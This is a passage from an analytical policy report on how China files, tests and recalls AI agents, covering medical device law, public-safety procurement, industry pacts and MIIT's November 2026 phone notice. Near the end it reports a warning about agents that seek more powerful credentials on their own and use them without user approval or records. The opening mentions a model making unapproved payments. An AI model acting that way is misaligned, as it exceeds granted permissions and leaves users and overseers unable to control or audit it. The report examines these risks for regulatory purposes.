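A small test would probably not catch this. If the company ran 300 simulated bookings with Model B, as many as there are questions in a refusal test, it would have about a 55% chance (0.998^300) of seeing no unapproved payment. It would need roughly 1,500 bookings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Software can run these overnight, which is much cheaper than refunding 200 travellers a month.

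Requiring a new filing for every change of model would overwhelm the regulators. If the 2,200 services and apps now filed or registered each changed models three times a year, there would be about 1,100 new cases every two months, compared with the 357 filings and registrations completed in September and October. Developers also rewrite instructions all the time, and suppliers often update a model without changing its name.

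Regulators seem to have gone to the other extreme so far. Of the more than 1,100 services on file at the start of September, only one had its filing details changed in September or October. More than one company almost certainly upgraded its model in that time. Probably either most upgrades do not count as changes for filing purposes or companies do not report them.

For phones, MIIT has chosen a middle course. Its notice requires manufacturers to keep a device consistent with the version that got network approval, and to report and retest it after a "major change". To upgrade agents on phones already in use, they need a plan that experts have assessed. It is hard to decide which changes are major. An engineer might consider a model swap minor if it leaves every permission unchanged, but it would matter a great deal to the 200 travellers.

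A more workable rule for agents would require a new filing when the company changes what the agent may do or for whom. The company would file again if it gave the agent a new permission, removed a user approval step, or offered the agent for a sensitive use such as booking patient transport for hospitals. If it changed the model, it would rerun the full-task tests and send the results to the regulator, and would file again only if the results were clearly worse. In the lower tier, the company could release the new version while the regulator reads the results, but in the upper tier it would have to wait, much as makers of medical devices do when they change a registered product.

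This would still miss changes that the travel company does not make itself. The agent may behave differently if the supplier updates Model B without notice or the railway redesigns its payment page. The company could require notice in its contract with the supplier, but it has no such contract with the railway. Regular retesting, even when no change is known, is probably the only way to catch changes made without notice.

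### Registration and digital identity

In point 4 of the guidelines, the three bodies propose a registration platform for agents, which is different from filing. The proposal is in the part on technical foundations, near the passage on standards, not in point 11. An agent could be registered on the platform without any regulator having looked at its safety.

The technical basis for registration is further along than the platform. According to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), SAMR aims to use the seven interconnection standards of June 2026 to create a unified identity framework for all agents.

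An agent's digital identity starts with a unique code, somewhat like a car's number plate. The standards add an identity account, credentials and a method of authentication, Yicai reported. Another system can use these to check that the code belongs to the agent presenting it. A separate description lists the agent's capabilities, so that a travel agent program can find a hotel-booking agent and work with it. At a ceremony in July, the organisers gave the first batch of more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries, Yicai later reported.

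A code helps to trace an agent after something has gone wrong, but it is less clear whether it would help with the model swap. If the ticket agent keeps the same code when Model B replaces Model A, a regulator who looks up the code also needs a dated record of the model behind it. The agent's permissions and latest test results would be just as important for filing. The standards are mainly meant to let agents from different companies work together, and a record that is good enough for that may not have enough detail for an inspector or for a recall, which depends on finding every affected copy.

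Use of the standards is voluntary, but MIIT's November notice calls for agents used on phones and other devices to carry a unique identity code "with reference to" the standards. It is debatable how binding that wording is, but phone makers are unlikely to contest it because they need MIIT's approval to sell new models. Providers of agents on websites have no comparable reason to get a code.

### Is filing a licence under another name?

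Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a licence through its own rules or opinions. A licence requires a law, a State Council regulation or decision, or in some cases local legislation. This limit does not apply to filing, so CAC could introduce a filing requirement for generative AI in a departmental rule.

Critics can fairly object that the filing of generative AI is in effect a licence, since a company may not launch until an authority has examined its product and given it a number. A formal licence would at least protect the applicant, because the authority normally has 20 working days to decide, can extend that by ten, and must give written reasons if it refuses. The Hangzhou company that had to guess why it failed would have been better off under an open licensing system. Delays could be worse for agents, since each new tool or model might require the provider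 to file again and wait.

The case for filing is that regulators cannot supervise products they do not know about. A dossier records who runs a service, what data went into it and how it performed in tests, and users and inspectors can trace the service by its filing number. If a filed model leaks identity numbers, CAC can contact the provider. Checking before launch can also catch faults before millions of people use the product.

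This is a good argument for collecting the information, but a weaker one for making everyone wait to launch. Algorithm providers file after launch, and the regulator still gets their information. For a shopping agent in the lower tier, filing shortly after launch would give CAC most of what it needs. The case for waiting is much stronger for an agent that schedules operations, because its first mistake may be irreversible. But for agents like that, regulators would do better to admit that they want a licence and find a legal basis for one.

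### The July 2026 redraft

A revision of the Measures on Internet Information Services may provide such a basis. The Measures are a State Council regulation from 2000, so they rank above anything CAC can issue by itself. Under the current version, a commercial website needs a licence, while a non-commercial one only has to file before it operates. On 3 July 2026 CAC published a second draft of a complete revision, with 94 articles in six chapters, according to Yicai.

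Article 8 of the draft would require anyone offering an internet information service to get approval from the telecoms authority first. Before applying, providers in fields such as news, education and finance would need any permit their sector regulator requires. Providers would have to stay within the scope of their approval (article 17) and meet the mandatory national standards for network products and services (article 10). The draft would also put the security assessment of services that can influence public opinion into a State Council regulation. A new section on AI services covers labels for generated content, prohibits forcing users to use AI services and provides for responses to larger AI safety risks.

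Wang Limei, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that internet information services now take many forms, including agents. She defended approval as a way to ensure that providers have basic security systems and technical capacity before they enter the market. On her reading, a company that offers an agent online would need approval whatever the agent's tier.

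That would be a firmer basis than the guidelines, but this kind of approval mostly concerns the provider. It would also come from the telecoms authority, while point 11 gives the leading role to CAC and the sector regulators. CAC would still have to write detailed rules on which agents to file and how to test them. The draft also fits hosted agents much better than programs that people install on their own computers, which may not involve an online service to approve.

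The comment period ended on 2 August 2026. As of early December there is no sign that the State Council has adopted the revision, so its provisions are not yet binding. According to Merits & Tree, NDRC said in July that work on a separate AI law was also being sped up. Until one of the two is in force, a provider can file an agent only under the existing headings, as a generative AI service or an algorithm.

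## Healthcare and public safety: two high-risk sectors

In healthcare, some agents may also fall under the much older category of medical devices, because China's drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), treats some software as a device. An agent that reads scans may therefore need registration, a clinical trial and a recall procedure, whatever CAC decides under point 11. Public safety has no obvious counterpart to the NMPA, although the three bodies promote agents in both sectors (points 26 and 31) and name both in point 3 as fields for mandatory standards.

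### When a medical agent is a device

In point 26, the three bodies promote uses ranging from analysing scans and managing medicines to drawing up treatment plans for individual patients.

Whether medical AI software counts as a medical device depends mainly on the data it uses. Principles that the NMPA issued in July 2021 define AI medical software as standalone software that applies AI to "medical device data" for a medical purpose. According to *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, an article about the use of DeepSeek's models in Chinese hospitals, this means objective data that medical devices produce, such as CT images, electrocardiograms and blood pressure readings. Data from ordinary equipment can also count, such as a digital photo used to diagnose a skin disease. Patients' complaints, the written conclusions of test reports, medical records and medical literature do not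 count by themselves, but software that combines them with device data can still be a device.

Applied to point 26, the test gives roughly these results:

| Use | Probably a device? |
|---|---|
| Analysing scans | Yes |
| Diagnosis and treatment plans | Yes, if the agent uses scans or other measurements |
| Managing medicines | Not if it tracks stock, but perhaps if it suggests doses from a patient's readings |
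| Scheduling operations | No |
| Managing medical records | No |
| Advice before a consultation | Not if it relies on the patient's words alone |
| Explaining reports | Not if it explains the written conclusions, but yes if it reads the scan itself |

A chat agent can become subject to medical device law partway through a conversation. A patient who types that her arm itches has given it no medical device data. If she then adds a photo and the agent names a skin disease, it is arguably doing the work of a medical device. Because classification depends on intended use, the provider can stay outside device law by blocking photos or stating a narrower purpose. But users can still enter medical data into an agent that isn't intended for it, as when a doctor pastes electrocardiogram readings into a general office agent.

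Officials do expect some agents to go through the medical device system. The Shenzhen Industry and Information Technology Bureau's call for projects, *2025年人工智能医疗器械创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), invites companies to develop diagnostic devices that combine large models with agents, in fields ranging from neurology to dermatology.

### Risk class, registration and testing

The State Council's Regulations on the Supervision and Administration of Medical Devices divide devices into three classes, from low risk (Class I) to relatively high risk (Class III). AI software normally falls into Class II or III, depending on what it does and how mature its algorithm is. According to *Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China*, an algorithm is mature when enough evidence shows that it is safe and effective. Software with a less mature algorithm goes into Class III if it supports clinical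 decisions and into Class II if it does not. An agent that only measures the volume of a bleed on a head scan could therefore be in Class II, while one that suggests there is a bleed would be in Class III.

Provincial regulators can approve Class II devices, but Class III devices need approval from the NMPA and usually a clinical trial. *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* (Zhang and Yan, 2026) lists 154 AI devices approved up to June 2025. Of these, 123 were Class III, and 116 of those had gone through clinical trials. Most of the 31 Class II devices were exempt from clinical evaluation. China Securities Journal (2026) gives a higher count of 207 Class III devices by early December 2025. At the recent pace of about 40 approvals a year, six months of new approvals cannot explain the gap, so the two counts probably use different definitions of AI devices.

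None of the 154 devices was for patients to use directly, so a company trying to register an agent that reads scans for patients at home would have few precedents, if any.

Registrations can be very narrow. One entry published by the Beijing Municipal Government covers release version 3 of InferRead CT Lung, which looks for lung nodules of at least 4 millimetres. Only trained doctors may use it, and they may not base clinical decisions on it alone. A hospital that let this software send findings straight to patients would be using it outside its registration. Device law therefore already determines which decisions a person must make when using individual products, while the three bodies only call for this to be determined in point 6.

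Testing continues after approval. Under the NMPA's *国家药监局综合司关于印发2026年国家医疗器械抽检产品检验方案的通知* (2026), laboratories check devices on the market against mandatory standards and the technical requirements in their registrations. Adverse-event rules in force since 2019 also require companies to report harm that a device caused, or might have caused, in normal use. Hospitals must report such events to both the company and a monitoring body.

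Standards for AI medical devices are at an earlier stage. On 6 May 2026, two days before the guidelines came out, SAMR approved a national working group on these standards and put the NMPA in charge, according to SESEC's *China To Establish National Intelligent Medical Device Standardization Working Group* (2026). If healthcare gets a mandatory standard for agents, the drafting may well start in that group.

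### The medical device recall rules

The recall rules are the *Provisions for Administration of Medical Device Recall* (2017) from the China Food and Drug Administration, the NMPA's predecessor. Inspectors still use these rules, which appear in the 2025 edition of the Beijing drug regulator's inspection checklist.

Under these rules, a company can recall a product without having it sent back. Permitted measures include warnings, repairs, better instructions and software upgrades, which the company can carry out where the product is. Whoever holds the registration has the duty to recall, and is therefore the "producer" for this purpose.

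A device is defective if any of these applies:

- it poses an unreasonable risk to health or life in normal use
- it fails a mandatory standard or the technical requirements in its registration
- the company broke the rules on manufacturing or distribution quality, which may have made the device unreasonably risky
- it needs a recall for some other reason

The second ground is particularly useful for AI. Every agent that reads scans makes mistakes, so one missed bleed does not prove a defect. But if a company registered its agent as finding 92% of bleeds and it finds only 85% on a new model of scanner, the regulator can hold the company to the registered figure.

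The company chooses the recall class according to the possible harm:

| Class | Possible harm | Deadline for telling hospitals and sellers | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | 1 day | The national regulator's website and major national media |
| II | Temporary or reversible | 3 days | The provincial regulator's website |
| III | Unlikely, but the device still needs a recall | 7 days | The provincial regulator's website |

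These recall classes are separate from the risk classes, so a Class III device can have a Class I recall. The company must report the recall to the regulators immediately and send them its investigation and recall plan within five working days. The provincial regulator can require the company to widen the recall, speed it up or raise its class. After the recall, the company has ten working days to assess whether it worked. If the regulator disagrees with the assessment, it can require another recall.

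If a company should have recalled a device but has not, its provincial regulator or the regulator that registered the device can order a recall. Either can also tell hospitals to stop using the device immediately. CAC has no such power under these rules, so the drug regulators would have to order the recall of a registered medical agent, even though CAC is the lead regulator in point 11. Fines under the rules are small, at most 30,000 yuan for failing to notify hospitals in time, but a company that refuses an ordered recall faces the penalties in the State Council's regulations.

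If an agent began missing small bleeds on head scans in 200 hospitals after an update, this would be a Class I recall, and the company would have a day to notify all the hospitals. The company could restore the previous version the same evening, but a new algorithm would take longer and might need the regulator's approval first.

The scans that the agent has already read are a harder problem. Tiantan produces 400 to 500 head CT reports a day, and at a hospital that busy, a fault that lasted 30 days would affect 12,000 to 15,000 reports. Doctors would need 3,000 to 5,000 hours to read those scans again, at 15 to 20 minutes each. The recall rules do not expressly require anyone to do this, because they cover the product rather than its past results. The company could include a warning in its recall plan, and the hospitals would then have to decide which patients to check first.

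The power to recall medical devices may soon have a stronger legal basis, resting on a law as well as on State Council regulations. The authorities released a draft Medical Device Administration Law for comment in August 2024, and SAMR made it one of its key legislative projects for 2026, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2026).

### Medical agents outside device law

The National Health Commission, which supervises hospitals and doctors more than software, is the main authority for the remaining agents. In November 2025, the commission and four other bodies issued opinions on promoting and regulating AI in healthcare (CCTV News, *Five Authorities Issue Opinions on Promoting and Regulating the Application of AI*, 2025). Like the May 2026 guidelines, these opinions are not binding.

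The commission's 2022 rules on online consultations are more specific. They prohibit AI software from replacing the doctor and ban the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. An agent can therefore ask a patient about symptoms before an online appointment, but a doctor must conduct the consultation and write the prescription.

Other requirements are mostly voluntary. In December 2025 the Internet Society of China published four standards for healthcare agents, which took effect a month later. They cover health consultation, checking the quality of medical records, writing records from speech, and follow-up calls to patients. Most of these uses fall outside medical device law. According to Shenzhen's health authority, hospitals that install DeepSeek's models themselves have had an expert consensus on how to do it since March 2025.

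Some uses are still hard to classify. The National Health Commission's 2024 list of AI uses includes software that searches imaging reports for omissions and contradictions. This software is probably a medical device if it compares the text with the scan, but probably not if it only reads the text.

An agent that device law doesn't cover can still do serious harm. A scheduling agent that confuses two patients' priorities might delay a cancer operation by weeks. The hospital can stop using it, and the patient may be able to sue. But the device rules don't require the supplier to warn other hospitals using the same agent, and the drug regulator cannot order a recall. To the patient, it is rather arbitrary that the one-day deadline applies to a faulty scan reader but not to a faulty scheduler.

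### Recalls of AI devices in the United States

There seems to be no published count of AI device recalls in China, so the best evidence on how often they happen comes from the United States. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the recall database of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, with 182 recall events in total, an average of about three per recalled device.

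Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 events, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, called 510(k). This route requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not to test it on patients in advance. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

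Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with it, and that devices from listed companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from unlisted companies. The team suggests that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that listed companies have more devices in use and more staff looking for faults.

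The link with clinical evidence looks weaker in a second study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had recalls. Of the devices without a clinical performance study, 7.8% had recalls, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, however, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect from having a clinical study.

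Most agents are software without hardware of their own. In this study, only 14 of the 664 standalone software products had a recall (2.1%), compared with 29 of the 239 products that combined software with hardware (12.1%). But Lee and colleagues warn that their count leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and the same is probably true of this study's count. A software company can often correct a fault in an ordinary update, so the lower rate could mean that standalone software has fewer faults, or that its makers fix more of them without calling the fix a recall.

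How people use a device matters too. Ren and colleagues found reports of use-related problems, such as operating a device in ways its maker did not expect, for 31 devices, 12 of which had a recall. The sample is small, but the result is a bad sign for agents, which people use in many unplanned ways.

Software updates seem to have caused few recalls of AI medical devices so far. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls by recorded root cause in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Software design accounted for 68 (42%) and changes to software for seven. Companies were still investigating another 37, so changes to software may have caused more than seven. Agents change far more often than the typical device in this sample, so updates could easily cause a larger share of their faults.

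A software recall can be a limited correction, as a recent American case shows. In March 2026 the FDA classified a correction to GE HealthCare's Centricity Universal Viewer, which displays medical images, as a Class II recall. *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the software could expose users' login details on hospital workstations. The recall covered only versions 7.0 to 7.0 SP2.0.1. A company can limit a recall in this way only if it knows which version each hospital runs.

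None of these rates applies directly to China, where nearly all Class III AI devices have been through a clinical trial, which might reduce recalls. The American figures are also dated. The number of cleared AI devices has since reached 1,357, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, and the newest ones have had little time to fail.

### Public safety: the state as buyer and user

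Point 31 covers two fields. In accidents and disasters, agents would monitor workplaces, give warnings, coordinate emergency response and dispatch rescuers. In the second field, which is closer to policing, they would spot abnormal behaviour, warn of threats and help with the response. The three bodies also promote "embodied" agents, meaning robots, for disaster rescue, security inspection and handling hazardous materials. A robot that patrols a railway station would fit under security inspection.

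Geopolitechs translates the field in point 3 as "public security" and the heading of point 31 as "public safety". The Chinese phrase *gonggong anquan* commonly means both, so the mandatory standards in point 3 could cover products ranging from gas alarms to police cameras.

Some buyers in this sector are private, such as the owners of mines and chemical plants. But for policing and emergency dispatch, a public body usually both buys and uses the agent. Local governments are also keen to find public safety uses. Guangdong's 2025 list of AI applications makes safety one of four priority sectors, and the province told the departments in charge to open up uses faster.

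A Shanghai Municipal Government tender gives some idea of how the state buys agents, although it covers government services, not policing. The city offered up to 65.98 million yuan for shared agents and knowledge bases, which the supplier must build on the city's model platform by the end of 2027. In such a purchase, the tender's technical requirements play much the same role as registration does for a medical device. They can specify what the agent must do and how the buyer will test it, but they bind only the winning bidder, and only in its dealings with that buyer.

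Deciding what counts as a defect is harder here than for a scan reader. If an agent at a station with 200,000 passengers a day wrongly flags one harmless passenger in a thousand, it raises 200 false alarms a day. Even if two passengers a day are a real threat and the agent catches both, 200 of its 202 alarms (99%) are wrong. A police chief might accept that to catch the two threats, while the 200 people whom officers stop might call the agent defective. A medical device has a registered figure that could settle whether it is defective, but the station agent may have no such figure outside its contract.

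### Who would file, test and recall a police agent

Public safety has some binding rules. Since April 2025, State Council regulations on public security video systems have required operators to file basic information with the local police, such as the location and number of cameras. A mandatory national standard from 2017 covers the security of networked video surveillance, including encryption and device authentication. Both concern cameras and networks, and complying with them would not show whether an agent recognises threats well. Other standards, including internal police ones, may go further.

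The filing system for generative AI would not help much either, because it covers services for the public, not a police force's own agent. That leaves the authorities named in point 11, which are CAC and the "relevant regulators". In policing, the relevant regulator is the Ministry of Public Security, whose local forces are the main users. It has institutes that test police equipment, so it probably has the skill to test agents. But it would be judging tools that its own officers had chosen and might not want to give up.

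Procurement law also requires a public buyer to verify that the supplier has delivered what the contract specifies, and for large or complex projects the buyer should bring in a recognised testing body. However, the Government Procurement Law does not apply to purchases that involve state secrets. It also deals mainly with delivery, but an agent may go wrong a year later, when its model changes. There is little public information on how police forces test agents after delivery or on the terms for faults in their contracts.

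The Cybersecurity Law comes closest to imposing a recall duty. A supplier that discovers a security flaw or vulnerability in a network product must fix it, tell users and report it to the authorities. This would cover a patrol robot that outsiders could hijack. It is much less clear that it covers a dispatch agent that confuses two streets with the same name and sends ambulances to the wrong one, because that is an error of judgment, not a security flaw. The recall rules for cars and consumer goods would not obviously apply to software that a police force buys.

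Even without a recall law, a city that finds a fault in an agent it has bought can stop paying, demand a correction or switch the agent off that afternoon, with no hearing or recall plan. This may be faster than anything in the medical rules. But other cities may be using the same agent, and neither the supplier nor the first city has much reason to tell them about the fault. A medical recall notice is meant to ensure that other users are told.

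People outside the police are even less likely to find out. A hospital patient can ask who read her scan, but a passenger whom police stop at a station may never learn that an agent picked him out. It is reasonable to withhold some details from the public, since criminals could exploit a notice that threat detection fails in the dark. But other police forces should still be told, and a confidential notice to every user would avoid that danger.

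The drug regulators can already order the recall of a registered scan reader under a specific article. For a threat-warning agent, CAC or the Ministry of Public Security would first have to find a legal basis, and there may not be one for faults unrelated to cybersecurity. A mandatory standard like the one mentioned in point 3 would help by setting a minimum performance and making it illegal to sell an agent that falls short. It would not by itself require anyone to warn other cities about a fault. Until a law does, public buyers could write that duty into their contracts, with the one-day deadline from the medical rules for the most serious faults.

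## Everyday agents: industry pacts and the rules for phones

Most people will encounter agents in a shopping app, in an office program or on a phone. For these uses, point 11 relies mainly on the companies that make and distribute agents, so users' protection depends on what those companies promise and whether anyone checks that they keep their promises. Phones are a partial exception, because in November 2026 MIIT used its control over telecoms equipment to set firmer rules for them.

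### The tools in points 11 to 14

Under self-assessment, a provider tests its own agent and decides whether the result is good enough. The three bodies do not name a standard for this, so providers can choose one. The China Software Industry Association published a standard on the safety of agents' actions in October 2025, and the Internet Society of China followed in December with one on what agents should be able to do in different uses. Both are voluntary, and a provider whose agent does badly on one can use the other or write its own checklist. Point 11 is also vague about the reporting duty.

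Point 12 calls for outside organisations to test agents' functions, performance, quality and compliance, and to recognise each other's results. Mutual recognition saves money, since a company that offers its agent through five app stores would need one test instead of five. But a company that picks and pays the laboratory has a reason to pick a lenient one, and the other stores would then accept its result. The three bodies also want test results to help users choose between agents. Users would need to see bad results as well as good ones to do that, but point 12 does not require anyone to publish a failure.

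In point 13, the three bodies encourage industry associations and large companies to write common rules on compliance, algorithms, intellectual property and fair competition. They also want platforms and providers to have fair user agreements that state each side's rights and responsibilities. These agreements are contracts, so a court can enforce them without a new law. If the train-ticket agent books the same seat twice, the agreement could settle who pays the 700 yuan. The company drafts the agreement, but China's Civil Code voids standard terms that unreasonably free the drafter from liability. Few people will go to court over a train ticket, but the rule does protect the traveller from the worst clauses.

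Point 14 proposes that industry organisations run credit ratings for companies in the agent market. The ratings would count four kinds of misconduct against a company: abusing technology, inducing people to spend, false advertising and concealing information about defects. The last is the closest the lower tier comes to a duty to tell users about a fault. But joining is voluntary, and a company that hides defects has little reason to join. The ratings would matter more if app stores or corporate buyers refused to deal with unrated companies, but the three bodies do not ask them to.

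Geopolitechs expects a general office agent to need mainly user authorisation, privacy protection, logging and controls for the employer. A careful company would build most of these anyway because corporate customers ask for them, though consumers are in a weaker position to do so.

### How app stores remove software

"Platform governance" in the English version of point 11 refers to distribution platforms, such as app stores. This tool has more force than the others because regulators have used it for years. CAC's 2022 provisions on mobile apps require stores to check the apps they carry, and to warn, suspend or remove those that break the rules. MIIT runs its own inspections for misuse of personal data. It gives the developers of failing apps a deadline, then has the stores remove any that aren't fixed in time. In December 2021 it had 106 apps removed this way, including that of the review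 site Douban.

CAC can act faster. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi two days after announcing a cybersecurity review of the company. AI apps now face the same treatment. Beijing's authorities took action against 57 apps and 2,337 accounts in their 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, according to *Science and Technology Daily*.

The Didi case also shows that removing an app from stores is a withdrawal rather than a recall. Didi stayed out of the stores until January 2023, but people who had already installed the app could still order rides.

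Removing an app from a store also can't target a single agent. One app can contain thousands of agents, so to remove one bad agent inside Doubao, a store would have to remove Doubao for everyone. Only ByteDance, which owns Doubao, can switch off agents inside the app, as it did with users' custom agents in July 2026. At a conference in November, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said that regulators could once decide whether an app belonged in a store, but agents keep changing and call on other agents, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible (People's Daily Online).

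### The July 2026 pact on personal data

The Internet Society of China, an association that MIIT supervises, released the first of the two industry pacts in July 2026 at a Beijing forum on users' rights. The pact deals with how agents collect, process and use personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

The first 31 companies to sign the pact include Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine (ByteDance's cloud business). 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) also names the delivery company Meituan. The pact therefore covers companies behind many of the agents that people in China use every day. The society released a separate pact for mini-programs, the small apps that run inside apps such as WeChat, which an agent may well use to order lunch. Tencent, Ant Group and Baidu signed that pact too.

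On enforcement, TechNode's short report mentions no monitor, complaint route or penalty, while 雷峰网 emphasises the example that leading companies will set. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, however, anyone can complain to the authorities about unlawful handling of personal data, and fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

Given such penalties, a pact that merely repeated the law would add little, but it could be useful if the companies agreed on details the law leaves open. For example, an agent that operates a phone may take a screenshot at every step, and the companies could agree to delete those screenshots when the task ends. They could also agree on how to handle other people's data, since an agent that reads a group chat to find the time of a dinner also reads messages from friends who never agreed to that.

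### The Wuzhen convention

The second pact, the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, is broader. Twenty organisations launched it on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the MIIT research institute, led the drafting. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) lists most of the others:

- internet companies, including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Baidu and Douyin, ByteDance's video business
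- phone makers: Huawei, Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi
- security companies: Sangfor, Qi An Xin and 360

Four of the founders' eight promised measures are mostly about building and spreading agents: shared infrastructure, interoperability, industrial use and wider access to the technology. The infrastructure measure covers ways for agents to register, find each other and route messages, and the industrial one includes cheaper development tools and model projects, according to 每日经济新闻's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共建智能体互联基础设施 加速智能体赋能千行百业* (2026). Much of this is still to come. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told *Science and Technology Daily* that connections between agents from different companies and platforms were still in technical trials.

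The other four measures cover trust, security, governance and users' rights. On security, the founders promise to improve risk assessment, monitoring and emergency cut-offs for agents that behave abnormally. They will also "strive" to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources, share information about risks and respond to them jointly. On governance, they promise compliance testing and a common stand against uses such as algorithmic exploitation and online crime, as 第一财经's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026) reports.

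The cut-off and the sharing of risk information would both help in a recall. A provider that can cut off an agent during an incident can also stop one it knows is faulty. If one company finds that a popular payment plug-in charges people twice, sharing the news could protect users of every other agent that relies on the plug-in. But none of the published accounts of the convention gives a deadline like the one-day limit for serious medical recalls.

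Monitoring is also thin. The founders promise to take the lead in carrying out the convention and to accept supervision by industry organisations and the public. But the public cannot easily supervise what happens inside a company's systems, and neither 快科技 nor ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) mentions a body that hears complaints or a penalty for breaking a promise. A commentary republished by DoNews notes that the convention is not binding and proposes three practical tests of its success: whether users know what they have authorised, whether the companies keep records of the key steps, and whether someone can find and stop an operation that goes wrong. An outsider with a phone could check the first in an afternoon, but checking the other two requires access to the provider's systems.

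Some companies say they already do much of this. Zhu Dianjun, a vice-president of Tencent, told *Science and Technology Daily* that the company's approach lets people monitor and halt agents at any point, automatically blocks dangerous operations and logs every use of data and tools. If that is accurate, Tencent gives up little by signing. The convention would make much difference only if it changed the behaviour of less careful companies, which have the least reason to join.

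### How voluntary are the pacts?

The convention's organisers present it as a way to carry out the part of the guidelines on industry self-discipline. Two of the three bodies that issued the guidelines, MIIT and CAC, also have close ties to the convention. CAICT belongs to MIIT, and the China Federation of Internet Societies, which organised the drafting, answers to CAC. The data protection office of the University of Hong Kong describes the guidelines as a typical top-down approach and contrasts them with the bottom-up framework for agents that Singapore published in January 2026.

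Phone makers have a particular reason to cooperate. A CAICT laboratory tests phones for network access, so a company that refused to sign would be turning down an institute that may test its next model. There is no public evidence that anyone applied pressure, and the companies also have their own reasons to sign, since common protocols would save them money and taking part in the drafting lets them shape rules that may later become compulsory.

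The companies were therefore probably less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. They may still not keep their promises, because a regulator can easily see who has signed but would have to inspect each agent to see who complies. Without inspections, official backing may do little more than help get companies to sign, though it could do more if MIIT or CAC later copied the promises into a binding rule.

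### The dispute over the Doubao phone

Tencent and ByteDance signed both pacts, directly or through a subsidiary. Less than a year earlier, they had been on opposite sides of a dispute over what an agent may do on a phone.

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153, a 3,499-yuan phone made by ZTE. The assistant read the screen and imitated a person's taps, using a system permission that ordinary apps cannot get. It could therefore compare a product's price in several shopping apps and put the cheapest offer in the basket, whether or not the shops had agreed to work with it. Many earlier assistants could act in another app only if its developer had built a connection for them.

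Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, was logging them out or blocking them from logging in. Shopping and banking apps also restricted the assistant. Tencent said that it had taken no special action and that the phone had probably triggered WeChat's existing security checks. On 3 December, ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Two days later it announced limits on using the assistant in banking and payment apps, in some games and to collect rewards automatically.

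Both sides had a reasonable case. ByteDance argued that the assistant acted only with the user's permission, and people are generally free to use their own phones as they like. To the app companies, software that taps the screen looks much like the tools fraudsters use to take over accounts, and a bank cannot easily tell them apart. The app companies also had commercial reasons to object, since an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product bypasses advertisements.

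The dispute was over whether an agent needs consent from an app's developer as well as from the user. Point 6 of the guidelines, published five months later, would not have resolved it. That point deals with what the user has authorised the agent to do, and the owner of a Doubao phone had authorised the agent to open WeChat.

### MIIT's notice of 6 November 2026

MIIT answered that question in its notice on devices with pre-installed agents. App stores are to have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may operate their apps. An agent may not force its way into an app whose developer has not agreed. A developer who doesn't respond is therefore treated as having refused, which largely favours the app companies.

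A phone's agent will have to decline a traveller's request to buy a ticket in the railway's app if the railway has not signed. The rule can improve security, because an app that expects agents can ask for extra confirmation before a payment. But a dominant company could keep rivals' agents out of its app while letting its own in. The Wuzhen convention is unlikely to prevent this. Its founders promise to lower the barriers between agents "in an orderly way" while respecting each other's legitimate interests, and a company could cite those interests whenever it wanted to refuse.

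The notice also covers the period before a phone goes on sale. Developers must check that an agent works properly with each device and operating system, and list the compatible models in the settings menu, Shanghai Securities News reported. During network-access testing, the manufacturer must have the device's fraud risk and anti-fraud capabilities assessed. Fraud is a sensible priority because the device can send messages and make payments, so a scammer who takes control of the agent could write to all the owner's contacts in the owner's name.

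The notice also calls for stricter management of permissions and communication functions. On the day it published the notice, the China Industrial Internet Research Institute warned about agents that look for more powerful credentials on their own and use them without asking the user. Such an agent leaves no record of approval and may delete things, according to People's Daily Online. A test that checks only the permissions the owner has granted would miss this behavior.

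### Updates to phones already in use

Some manufacturers used to release updates before reporting them. Now manufacturers must first give MIIT a plan stating when the update will happen, how many and which users will get it, and what safeguards apply (Shanghai Securities News). Xinhua says expert assessment and consultation come before the update reaches users. People's Daily Online says the manufacturer also submits a report after the upgrade and may formally offer the service only once experts have assessed it. The two accounts are consistent if the manufacturer first tries the update on a limited group, which would also explain why the plan must specify which users get it.

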